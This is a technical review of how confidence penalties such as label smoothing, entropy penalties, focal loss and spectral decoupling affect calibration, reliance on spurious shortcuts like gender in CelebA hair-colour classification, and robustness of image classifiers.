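# Confidence penalties against spurious shortcuts: effects on generalisation and adversarial robustness

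## What are over-confidence and shortcuts, and why might curing one cure the other?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into classes and assigns a probability to each class. Neural-network classifiers have two well-documented faults. Many are over-confident, meaning that the probability they assign to their answers is higher than the share of those answers that are correct. Many also rely on shortcuts, which are cues that go with the correct label in the training data but not in some other data. A confidence penalty is any change to training that discourages very confident outputs. Such penalties act on over-confidence directly, but it is harder to tell whether they also weaken a model's reliance on shortcuts.

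### Blond men in CelebA

CelebA is a public collection of celebrity photographs, and a common exercise is to train a network to tell blond hair from hair of any other colour. The training set has 162,770 pictures. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) gives the breakdown:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |
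| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |

Blond men make up 0.85% of the pictures. 98% of the men are not blond, so a network that can recognise a man can guess his hair colour very accurately without using the hair.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on this task. They used standard training, which minimises the average loss over the training pictures and which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The network labelled 94.8% of new pictures correctly, but only 41.1% of those showing blond men. Only 180 of the 19,962 test pictures show blond men, so the 106 errors on them lowered its overall accuracy by about half a percentage point.

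Worst-group accuracy makes such a failure visible. It is the lowest accuracy in any group when the test set is divided by both label and shortcut (here, into the four cells of the table). On the training pictures, the same network scored at least 99.9% in every group, including blond men. It had apparently memorised the exceptions, which helped little with new exceptions.

### Shortcuts, stable features and chance correlations

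*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. The word also refers to the feature such a rule relies on. In the paper's toy example, a small network was trained on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the network learned to classify them by position. It classified new pictures well when they followed this pattern, but did no better than guessing when they didn't. Shape was the stable feature, meaning its link to the label holds both in training and in later use.

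An ordinary test set contains new images from the same distribution as the training images. A shifted test set comes from a different distribution, and its designer can even make the shortcut misleading. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes images of digits in which colour correlates with class. This correlation is reversed in the test images, so a model that relies on colour alone should do worse than chance.

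Chance correlations differ from shortcuts, although many papers call both "spurious features". *Adversarial Unlearning* (Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2022) explains that pure noise can line up with the labels in a finite sample. With ten training images from two classes and 10,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so about ten will match perfectly by luck. An ordinary test set exposes these matches because they don't recur in new data, but it doesn't expose a shortcut such as gender in CelebA, which is as useful in the test set as in training. A method can therefore raise ordinary test accuracy by removing chance correlations while leaving every shortcut in place.

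### Confidence and calibration

For each class $k$ a network computes a raw score $z_k$, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits (2, 1, 1), the probabilities are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The model's confidence is the largest of these, 0.58. Multiplying every logit by five gives (10, 5, 5) and raises the confidence to 0.99.

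Training usually minimises cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class and the logarithm is natural. If the top class is correct, the loss is 0.55 with the small logits and 0.013 with the large ones; if one of the other classes is correct, it is 1.55 and 5.01 respectively. Entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It drops from 0.98 to 0.08 when the logits grow fivefold; the maximum for three classes is 1.10.

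Calibration is about many predictions at once. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is right:

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the departure from this. One sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by bin size:

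$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at confidence 0.95 and gets 48 right (accuracy 0.80), then makes 40 at confidence 0.65 and gets 26 right (accuracy 0.65). Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The ECE depends on the choice of bins, and Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues warn that estimates of it can be strongly biased (*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2021).

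The standard evidence for over-confidence comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). It compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53%. Most of the other networks tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%. Calibration got worse with more depth, more width and less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though the paper did not claim that these factors caused the change.

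This is no longer true of every network. Minderer and colleagues found that vision transformers and other newer designs were both accurate and well calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that even newer networks were *under*-confident on familiar data. For example, ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet, but its confidence was too low, which gave it an ECE of 0.094. Shifted data still generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in both old and new networks.

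### Adversarial examples

Some of the most confident mistakes occur on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model misclassifies them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x, y)\bigr)$$

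The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. The attack moves every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction. These small changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. With 784 pixels, $m$ = 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the shift is about 3.9, easily enough to overturn a lead of 1, as in the logits (2, 1, 1). On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

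Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Bigl(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of one step, and $\Pi$ pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used PGD both to attack networks and to train them on attacked images, which is called adversarial training. One network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD, so testing a defence only with FGSM can considerably overstate its robustness.

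Setlur and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, claim that the directions in which adversarial attacks move an input consist largely of spurious features. If so, a model that relies on fewer of these shortcuts should be harder to attack.

### The hypothesis

The case for treating shortcuts with a confidence penalty runs in three steps.

1. Cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence rises, even when the answer is already right. Going from (2, 1, 1) to (10, 5, 5) changes no answer and cuts the loss from 0.55 to 0.013. Guo and colleagues trace over-confidence to this: once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident.
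2. The easiest feature supplies that confidence first. Standard training favours an attribute that correlates strongly with the label and is relatively easy to learn, according to a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. By the time the shortcut has pushed confidence to 0.99, the example has almost no influence left on the weights, because the gradient on the correct logit has size $1 - p_y$. That is 0.42 at the small logits and 0.013 at the large ones.
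3. A limit on confidence might therefore leave room for other features.

Some evidence supports blaming the loss function. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied tasks in which the stable feature completely determines the label and the shortcut adds no information. Models trained in the standard way still relied on the shortcut. They attributed this to a preference for large margins, meaning a wide gap between the correct class's score and the others.

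The third step is the doubtful one, because a network can obey a limit on confidence by shrinking all its logits while keeping the same mixture of features, including the shortcut. Constraining a network can even reduce its accuracy on rare groups. When Sagawa and colleagues greatly increased the penalty on large weights in standard training, worst-group accuracy fell from 41.1% to 37.8% on CelebA and from 60.0% to 21.3% on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The constrained networks could no longer fit every training picture, and they fit the rare groups worst. Because a weight penalty is not a confidence penalty, these results are a reason for caution rather than a refutation.

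Lower confidence can also help on shifted data even when a model doesn't unlearn its shortcuts. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, averaged the weights of a pre-trained network with those of a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet. The fine-tuned copy was over-confident on shifted data and dominated the average. Fine-tuning it with methods that prevent over-confidence raised accuracy by about 1.9 points across five shifted versions of ImageNet. They attribute the gain to a better balance between the two models, each with its own spurious features.

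### Why calibration alone cannot be the cure

If over-confidence itself caused the errors on blond men, the easiest fix would be temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single constant $T$, the temperature, after training. $T$ is chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out data. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of their CIFAR-100 ResNet from 16.53% to 1.26%.

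Temperature scaling did not change the predicted class. Dividing the logits (10, 5, 5) by $T$ = 5 gives (2, 1, 1), which lowers confidence from 0.99 to 0.58, but the first class still wins. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that a higher temperature never lowers the entropy of a classifier's output, and that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that always preserves the predicted class. At any temperature, the CelebA network would still misclassify the same 106 blond men, with lower or higher confidence.

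A model can be well calibrated while using only the shortcut. For example, a classifier could predict hair colour from gender alone, giving "not blond" a probability of 0.98 for every man and 0.76 for every woman, the true proportions in the training set. Its calibration on that set is essentially perfect and its accuracy is 85%, but it gets every blond person wrong.

Recalibration is also fragile under shift. Hekler and colleagues tuned the temperature of EVA, another recent network, on ordinary images and then tested it on heavily corrupted ones. At the worst level of corruption, its ECE was 0.034 higher than with no recalibration.

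Lowering confidence could weaken a shortcut only during training, when it can change what the network learns. Label smoothing lowers confidence by assigning a little target probability to the wrong classes, and an entropy penalty does so by increasing the loss for low-entropy outputs.

### Four outcomes

Any such method can affect four things, each of which needs its own measurement:

- calibration, usually as ECE;
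- ordinary accuracy, on test data from the training distribution;
- accuracy when the shortcut fails, as worst-group accuracy or accuracy on a shifted test set;
- accuracy under attack, preferably by PGD or something stronger.

These can move in opposite directions. In one training run by Guo and colleagues, test error fell from 29% to 27% while cross-entropy on the test data got worse. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues report in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) that, across 420 networks and eight tasks, improving calibration on shifted data often worsened it on familiar data. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the same design trained only on clean images.

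## How do penalties on all predictions work, and do they improve ordinary test accuracy?

The simplest confidence penalties treat every training example alike, whether or not it looks suspicious. The three common ones are label smoothing, the entropy penalty and focal loss. All three discourage extreme confidence, and in some experiments they also raise ordinary test accuracy. On images, the gain is usually only a few tenths of a percentage point, and it tends to disappear when the network is already protected in some other way against overfitting (learning patterns that appear in the training sample only by chance).

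### Label smoothing

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced label smoothing as one of several improvements to an image network. In standard training, the target for a picture of a cat is probability 1 for "cat" and 0 for everything else. Label smoothing takes a small share $\varepsilon$ of that probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$q_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[k=y] + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

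The loss is the cross-entropy against this new target, $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$. Its gradient with respect to a logit is just the model's probability minus the target:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

With ten classes and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the right class and 0.01 for each of the others. The gradient is zero when the probabilities match these targets. The gap between two logits equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities, so the right logit then leads by log(0.91/0.01), about 4.5. A lead of 10 would raise the loss from 0.50 to 0.90. Plain cross-entropy has no finite optimum, because its target for the right class is 1 and softmax reaches 1 only with an infinite lead. (Some papers spread $\varepsilon$ over the wrong classes only, which makes the best lead 4.4.)

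Smoothing therefore affects even examples that the network already classifies correctly. At a confidence of 0.99, the gradient on the correct class's logit is 0.99 − 0.91 = +0.08, so the next training step lowers that logit.

The method is still a standard baseline. The uncertainty software library *probly* (2026) includes it in its benchmark with $\varepsilon$ fixed at 0.1, alongside a gentler, related method called label relaxation. Label relaxation has zero loss when the wrong classes together get at most a share $\alpha$ of the probability. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 has zero loss, so training doesn't push that probability back down.

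### The entropy penalty

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, made the penalty explicit. They subtracted the entropy of the output, times a weight $\beta$, from the usual loss:

$$L = -\log p_y - \beta H(p)$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y] + \beta\, p_k\,(\log p_k + H)$$

If the wrong classes share the leftover probability equally and the right logit exceeds each of theirs by $g$, the second formula gives a gradient on the right logit of $-(1-p_y)(1-\beta p_y g)$. Training raises the logit until $p_y g = 1/\beta$ and lowers it above that, so this penalty also has a finite optimum. With ten classes, a weight of $\beta = 0.1$ barely restricts the model, because the optimum is at a lead of about 10 and a confidence of 0.9996. A weight of 1 puts it at a lead of 2.1 and a confidence of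 only 0.48.

Both penalties use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's output is from the uniform distribution, but they take the two distributions in opposite orders, which changes the result. The smoothing term grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero, whereas the entropy term is bounded. Pereyra and colleagues also tried a version of the entropy penalty that acts only when entropy drops below a threshold. This seemed to speed up training, but they could mostly match its results without the threshold.

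### Focal loss

Focal loss comes from a different problem. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, were training a detector that checks about 100,000 candidate regions per image, nearly all of them empty background. These easy cases swamped the loss, so they scaled the loss down wherever the model was already doing well:

$$L = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

Focal loss with $\gamma$ = 2 cuts an example's loss to a hundredth of its usual value when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. Average precision on COCO, a standard detection benchmark, rose from 31.1 to 34.0.

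Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, later used the same loss for calibration. They proved that it is an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the labels minus $\gamma$ times the output's entropy, so lowering it also tends to favour high entropy. The gradient on the right logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = (1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,(\gamma\, p_y \log p_y + p_y - 1)$$

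This gradient is never positive, so focal loss never lowers the correct class's logit, but its upward push fades much sooner than that of cross-entropy. The table applies the three gradient formulas to the correct class's logit in a ten-class problem, with the remaining probability split equally among the other nine classes. A negative number means that training raises the logit.

| Loss | Gradient at $p_y$ = 0.50 | Gradient at $p_y$ = 0.99 | Best confidence |
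|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.50 | −0.010 | 1, never reached |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 | −0.41 | +0.080 | 0.91 |
| Entropy penalty, $\beta$ = 0.1 | −0.45 | −0.003 | 0.9996 |
| Entropy penalty, $\beta$ = 1 | +0.05 | +0.057 | 0.48 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma$ = 2 | −0.30 | −0.000003 | 1, never reached |

These numbers fit poorly with the hypothesis that limiting confidence leaves room for other features. The concern about standard training was that a shortcut can satisfy the loss before the network learns anything else. Label smoothing makes this easier, because an example stops changing the weights once the network's confidence in its label reaches 0.91, and a shortcut alone can produce that confidence.

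### How much accuracy improves

In the original ImageNet test, label smoothing cut the error of the Inception network from 23.1% to 22.8%. The share of pictures whose true class was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 6.3% to 6.1%. Pereyra and colleagues then tried smoothing and the entropy penalty on six benchmarks:

| Task and measure | Baseline | Label smoothing | Entropy penalty |
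|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST handwritten digits, error (%) | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, error (%) | 7.04 | 6.89 | 6.77 |
| Penn Treebank text, perplexity (lower is better) | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| TIMIT speech, phoneme error (%) | 23.2 | 21.6 | 22.0 |
| Wall Street Journal speech, word error (%) | 14.2 | 11.3 | 12.7 |
| English–German translation, BLEU (higher is better) | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 |

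The gains are substantial for speech but small for images, and on MNIST the differences are about the size of the reported uncertainty (0.06 points). On CIFAR-10, the entropy penalty helped only when the network was trained without the usual data augmentation, which adds shifted or mirrored copies of the pictures. In translation, both penalties added more than one BLEU point to a network trained without dropout (switching off random units during training), but almost nothing to one trained with it.

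This is roughly the pattern to expect if the penalties mainly suppress chance correlations. Augmentation and dropout also suppress them, so the penalties add less when those methods are already in use. Ordinary test accuracy does not show whether the penalties also weaken shortcuts.

The MNIST result also suggests that the accuracy gain did not come from better calibration. The best penalty weight was 1, for which the optimal confidence is 0.48, yet the network classified almost 99% of the test digits correctly. If training brought its confidence anywhere near that optimum, the network was badly under-confident.

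Later comparisons are less favourable. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found that label smoothing of 0.1 changed accuracy from 86.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, and left it at 80.9% on ImageNet. Mukhoti and colleagues compared losses with plain cross-entropy on eleven pairings of dataset and network. Label smoothing lowered test error in three pairings and raised it in eight. Their version of focal loss, which sets $\gamma$ separately for each example, lowered it in six and raised it in five. Most of these changes were under one percentage point.

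Tuning a penalty for calibration can lower accuracy a lot. In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) set each penalty's strength to give the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on the test data. Focal loss cut the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 19.5% to 2.3%, but accuracy fell from 64.6% to 60.4%. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts, the ECE fell from 20.8% to 3.8% and accuracy from 72.9% to 59.2%. Label smoothing lowered accuracy much less, by about 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 and hardly at all on 20 Newsgroups.

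### What label smoothing erases

Müller and colleagues also studied how smoothing changes the network's internal representations. The last layer holds one template per class, and a class's logit is high when the representation of the input is close to that class's template. Smoothing trains the network to make the correct class's logit exceed every wrong class's logit by the same amount. The representation of a training image therefore moves close to the template for its class and to about the same distance from all the others, so the representations of each class form a tight cluster.

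They illustrated the drawback with two breeds of poodle and a fish, the tench. After standard training, some poodle pictures lay nearer to the tench cluster than others, so the representation held some information about how much each poodle resembled a tench. Training with smoothing removed almost all of this information.

The loss matters for distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". On MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout and ordinary labels had an error of 0.67%, and its student had an error of 0.74%. Training the teacher with label smoothing lowered its own error to 0.59% but raised its student's to 0.91%. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes how general this result is and argues that the benefits of smoothing the teacher usually outweigh the harm.

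The experiments give little support to the idea that the erased information might include the shortcut. The clusters were tight on training images, which a network can achieve partly by memorising, and on CIFAR-100 they spread out again on new images. Müller and colleagues did not test data with a known shortcut. There is also a theoretical argument in the other direction. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) concludes that smoothing can make a model learn more diverse input features.

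### Recalibration afterwards

Label smoothing improves calibration in most of these tests. In experiments by Müller and colleagues, it cut the ECE from 0.150 to 0.024 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.071 to 0.035 on ImageNet. Temperature scaling did slightly better on both (0.021 and 0.022).

Networks trained with label smoothing are less well calibrated after temperature scaling than networks trained with plain cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues trained networks on four datasets and applied temperature scaling to their outputs. On CIFAR-10, the resulting ECE was 0.95% for plain cross-entropy, 1.39% for focal loss and 2.54% for label smoothing. Plain cross-entropy also beat both on the other three datasets. They explain that these penalties lower average confidence to match average accuracy without improving how confidence ranks the examples. In standard training, examples that the network learns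 early end up with larger top logits than examples it learns late. The penalties reduce this difference, and later rescaling cannot recover it.

Mukhoti and colleagues got a different result for focal loss. In all eleven of their pairings, their version had a lower ECE than cross-entropy after temperature scaling, for example 2.0% against 3.4% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. The disagreement may come from the tuning. Wang and colleagues used one fixed $\gamma$ per dataset, picked for its ECE before temperature scaling, and some of those values were strong enough to reduce accuracy. Both papers found that label smoothing had a worse ECE than cross-entropy after temperature scaling, in all eleven of Mukhoti and colleagues' pairings and on all four of Wang and colleagues' datasets.

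More generally, *h-calibration* (2025) criticises penalties on confident outputs for still lacking a theoretical link to any measure of miscalibration.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

For many uses, how a network's answers rank by confidence matters more than the confidence level itself. A system that hands its doubtful cases to a person, for example, needs its errors to have lower confidence than its correct answers. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, varied only the amount of smoothing and found that more smoothing made this ranking worse, both in classifying ImageNet pictures and in labelling street scenes pixel by pixel. With error among accepted ImageNet answers limited to 1%, the smoothed networks could accept almost no answers.

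Compared with cross-entropy, label smoothing adds a term to the gradient that pushes the top logit down in proportion to the probability that the top class is correct. Predictions that are probably right therefore lose the most confidence. If two predictions would have had equal confidence under standard training, smoothing can give the lower confidence to the one that is more likely to be correct.

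Shifted data made the problem worse. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and looked at the most confident tenth of all predictions:

| Training | Error on photographs in the top tenth | Error on sketches in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Smoothing 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% |
| Smoothing 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% |

Smoothing lowered the overall error rate on the mixture but put many mistakes among the most confident tenth of predictions. This makes confidence a less reliable warning that a shortcut has failed, because the warning is needed on unfamiliar inputs. Dividing the logits by their overall size at test time restored most of the ranking by confidence, although it did little for networks trained without smoothing.

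Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that most methods for improving confidence estimates, including popular calibration methods, make misclassified inputs harder to detect, as label smoothing does.

### Calibration and the generalisation gap

If confidence penalties can improve calibration without improving accuracy, how are the two related? Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, offer the clearest account. They start from an inequality that is true of any model:

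$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + |\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}|$$

Two empirical claims have been made about networks trained with cross-entropy. First, calibration error on the training set is close to zero, even when the network still makes many training errors. Second, the difference between test and training calibration error is no larger than the generalisation gap, which is the difference between test error and training error. Together they imply that the expected calibration error (ECE) on test data is at most about as large as the generalisation gap.

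They tested this mainly on synthetic pictures of cars and trucks, with several kinds of network. In one run, a vision transformer trained on 10,000 pictures had a test error above 20% early in training, but an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.05, because it did about equally badly on training and test pictures. As it began to memorise the training set, its test error fell and its test ECE rose. In the limit, a network that fits every training example gives every answer a confidence near 1, so its test ECE equals its test error.

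Models can be over-confident in this way without being huge networks. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that even logistic regression is over-confident, with a calibration error of order $d/n$ for $d$ input dimensions and $n$ examples. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) gives a theoretical condition for calibration to carry over from training to test data, which is roughly that the model's behaviour has the same statistics on both.

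If the two claims hold, anything that narrows the generalisation gap, such as more data or heavier augmentation, also lowers the upper bound on calibration error. But a low ECE doesn't imply a small gap, because temperature scaling lowers ECE without changing the gap.

The argument also doesn't explain why label smoothing works. Carrell and colleagues limit their claims to cross-entropy, and the first claim fails under smoothing by design. A ten-class network that fits all its training examples at the smoothed optimum has an accuracy of 100% and a confidence of 0.91, so its training ECE is 0.09. It can still be well calibrated on new data if its confidence there happens to match its accuracy. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the best strength of each penalty fell as they gave a network more training data and its accuracy rose.

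The bound also applies to an average over ordinary test data. The CelebA network of Sagawa and colleagues had a generalisation gap of about 5 points. If the bound holds for this network, its ECE is at most about 5%, even though it mislabels most blond men. On a shifted test set, the gap between training and test error can be very large, in which case the bound rules out few ECE values.

### Same confidence, different features

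All three penalties depend only on the model's probabilities and the label. Suppose the hair-colour network gives two dark-haired men a probability of 0.98 for "not blond", in one case because it detected dark hair and in the other because it detected a man. Both pictures produce the same gradient on the logits, so the loss does not distinguish the prediction based on the shortcut from the one based on hair colour.

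Label smoothing can make a model less confident while increasing the shortcut's share of its prediction, as a small linear model shows. Suppose the right class leads by 5, with 4 coming from the shortcut and 1 from the stable feature, and both features have the value 1 on every example in question. If the best lead under label smoothing is 4.5, training takes 0.25 off each weight, leaving 3.75 and 0.75. The shortcut's share of the lead rises from 80% to 83%. Only examples on which the two features disagree can change the weights by different amounts, and a penalty that treats all examples alike doesn't target those examples.

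## Can limiting the size of a network's outputs make it learn more than the easiest feature?

Unlike the three penalties described so far, spectral decoupling was designed to counter shortcuts. It adds the squared size of the logits to the loss. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Gradient Starvation* because a network that has learned one strong feature may have too little training signal left to learn others. The method has a clear theory, and in its first tests it doubled accuracy on blond men in CelebA. Later results are mixed, and the largest gains came after tuning that used either the test data or knowledge of the shortcut.

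### How one feature starves another

Take a task with two classes and a network with a single logit, positive for one class and negative for the other. Let $m$ be the logit multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the correct class, so that $m$ is positive when the network is right. The cross-entropy loss and the size of its gradient are

$$L = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\right| = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} = 1-p_y$$

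Before training, $m$ is near 0 and the gradient is 0.5. Once a shortcut has raised $m$ to 5, the gradient is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. This gradient multiplies every update the example makes to the network's weights, including the weights that could come to detect a stable feature.

Examples that break the shortcut, however, have large gradients. If the shortcut gives one of them an $m$ of −5, its gradient is 0.993, close to the maximum. In CelebA, pictures of blond men therefore keep a strong influence for as long as the network gets them wrong. But there are few of them, and a large network can memorise them.

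Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate starvation with two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a gap of 0.1 between the classes, and the boundary became almost straight and passed very close to some of the points. The horizontal coordinate was enough to bring the loss close to zero, so the network did not use the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary, but spectral decoupling did.

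Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can help when the strongest feature is just as useful in later data, because ignoring the weaker ones protects the network from overfitting. Anyone who uses a method to remove starvation is therefore assuming that the strongest feature will fail in later data.

### The definition and the theorem

The formal account replaces the network with a linear approximation around its starting weights, which is accurate for very wide networks. Let each row of a matrix $\Phi$ hold the gradient of one training example's logit with respect to all the weights, and let $Y$ be the diagonal matrix of labels, +1 or −1. A singular value decomposition splits their product into independent directions:

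$$Y\Phi = USV^{\top}$$

Each row of $V^{\top}$ is a "feature", the matching singular value $s_j$ is its strength, and column $j$ of $U$ holds its weight in each example. The network's response to the features is $z = U^{\top}m$, where $m$ now lists the values for all the examples. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger lowers the final response to $j$:

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

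A feature in this sense is a direction in the space of weights, and it need not match a property that a person would name, such as colour or shape.

The theorem concerns a linearised network with two classes and two features, trained with cross-entropy and weak weight decay. If the features are slightly mixed across examples and one is stronger, the stronger one reduces how much the network learns of the other. The proof uses further approximations and describes only the end result of training, not the order in which a real network learns features. Pezeshki and colleagues ran their experiments on ordinary networks, where these assumptions don't hold exactly.

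### Why penalise logits instead of weights?

Weight decay adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, where $\theta$ is the list of all weights. Spectral decoupling replaces this with a penalty on the logits $\hat{y}$:

$$L = \sum_i \log(1+e^{-m_i}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat{y}\|^2$$

To compare the two, Pezeshki and colleagues rewrite training in terms of one variable per example, $\alpha_i$, which ends up equal to the example's gradient $1/(1+e^{m_i})$. With learning rate $\eta$, it changes as follows:

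$$\text{weight decay:}\quad \dot\alpha = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{\lambda}US^2U^{\top}\alpha\right)$$

$$\text{logit penalty:}\quad \dot\alpha = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\alpha\right)$$

Under weight decay, the change in each example's $\alpha_i$ depends on the others through the matrix $US^2U^{\top}$, which strong features dominate. This matrix cancels out under the logit penalty, so each $\alpha_i$ changes independently.

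The end point follows from setting the second equation to zero. Because $\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$ equals $m$ there, each example must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} = \lambda m$$

This is also the optimum for a single example trained alone. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the logit settles at about 1.63, which gives a confidence of 0.84. The equation is the same for every training example, so all of them reach the same logit if the network is flexible enough. The responses $U^{\top}m$ then no longer depend on the strengths $s_j$, so no feature can starve another.

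At this point the cross-entropy gradient on each example's logit still has a magnitude of 0.163, about 24 times its value at a logit of 5. But the penalty's gradient is equal and opposite, so the net gradient is zero and the network does not go on learning new features from the example. Any benefit has to come from the combination of features that gives all the examples the same logit.

A linear model with two features makes this concrete. Suppose the stable feature is always +1 or −1 in line with the label. The shortcut is five times larger, at +5 or −5, and points to the wrong class in 10% of the training examples. Minimising the average loss plus each penalty gives these solutions:

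| Penalty | Logit from stable feature | Logit from shortcut | $m$ when shortcut is right | $m$ when shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On weights, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 1.18 | 1.43 | 2.61 | −0.25 |
| On weights, $\lambda$ = 0.01 | 2.93 | 1.15 | 4.08 | 1.78 |
| On logits, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 1.63 | 0 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

The stronger weight penalty makes the model misclassify every exception. The weaker one avoids that but leaves the shortcut in use. The logit penalty removes the shortcut completely, because any reliance on it would give the two kinds of example different logits. (Puli and colleagues argue for aiming at equal margins directly.)

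This success depends on the training examples where the shortcut is wrong. If the shortcut were right in every example, the logit penalty would depend only on the sum of the two features' contributions to the logit, so it would not favour either feature. With gradient descent from zero weights, the shortcut would then contribute 96% of the logit, the same share as with the weight penalty.

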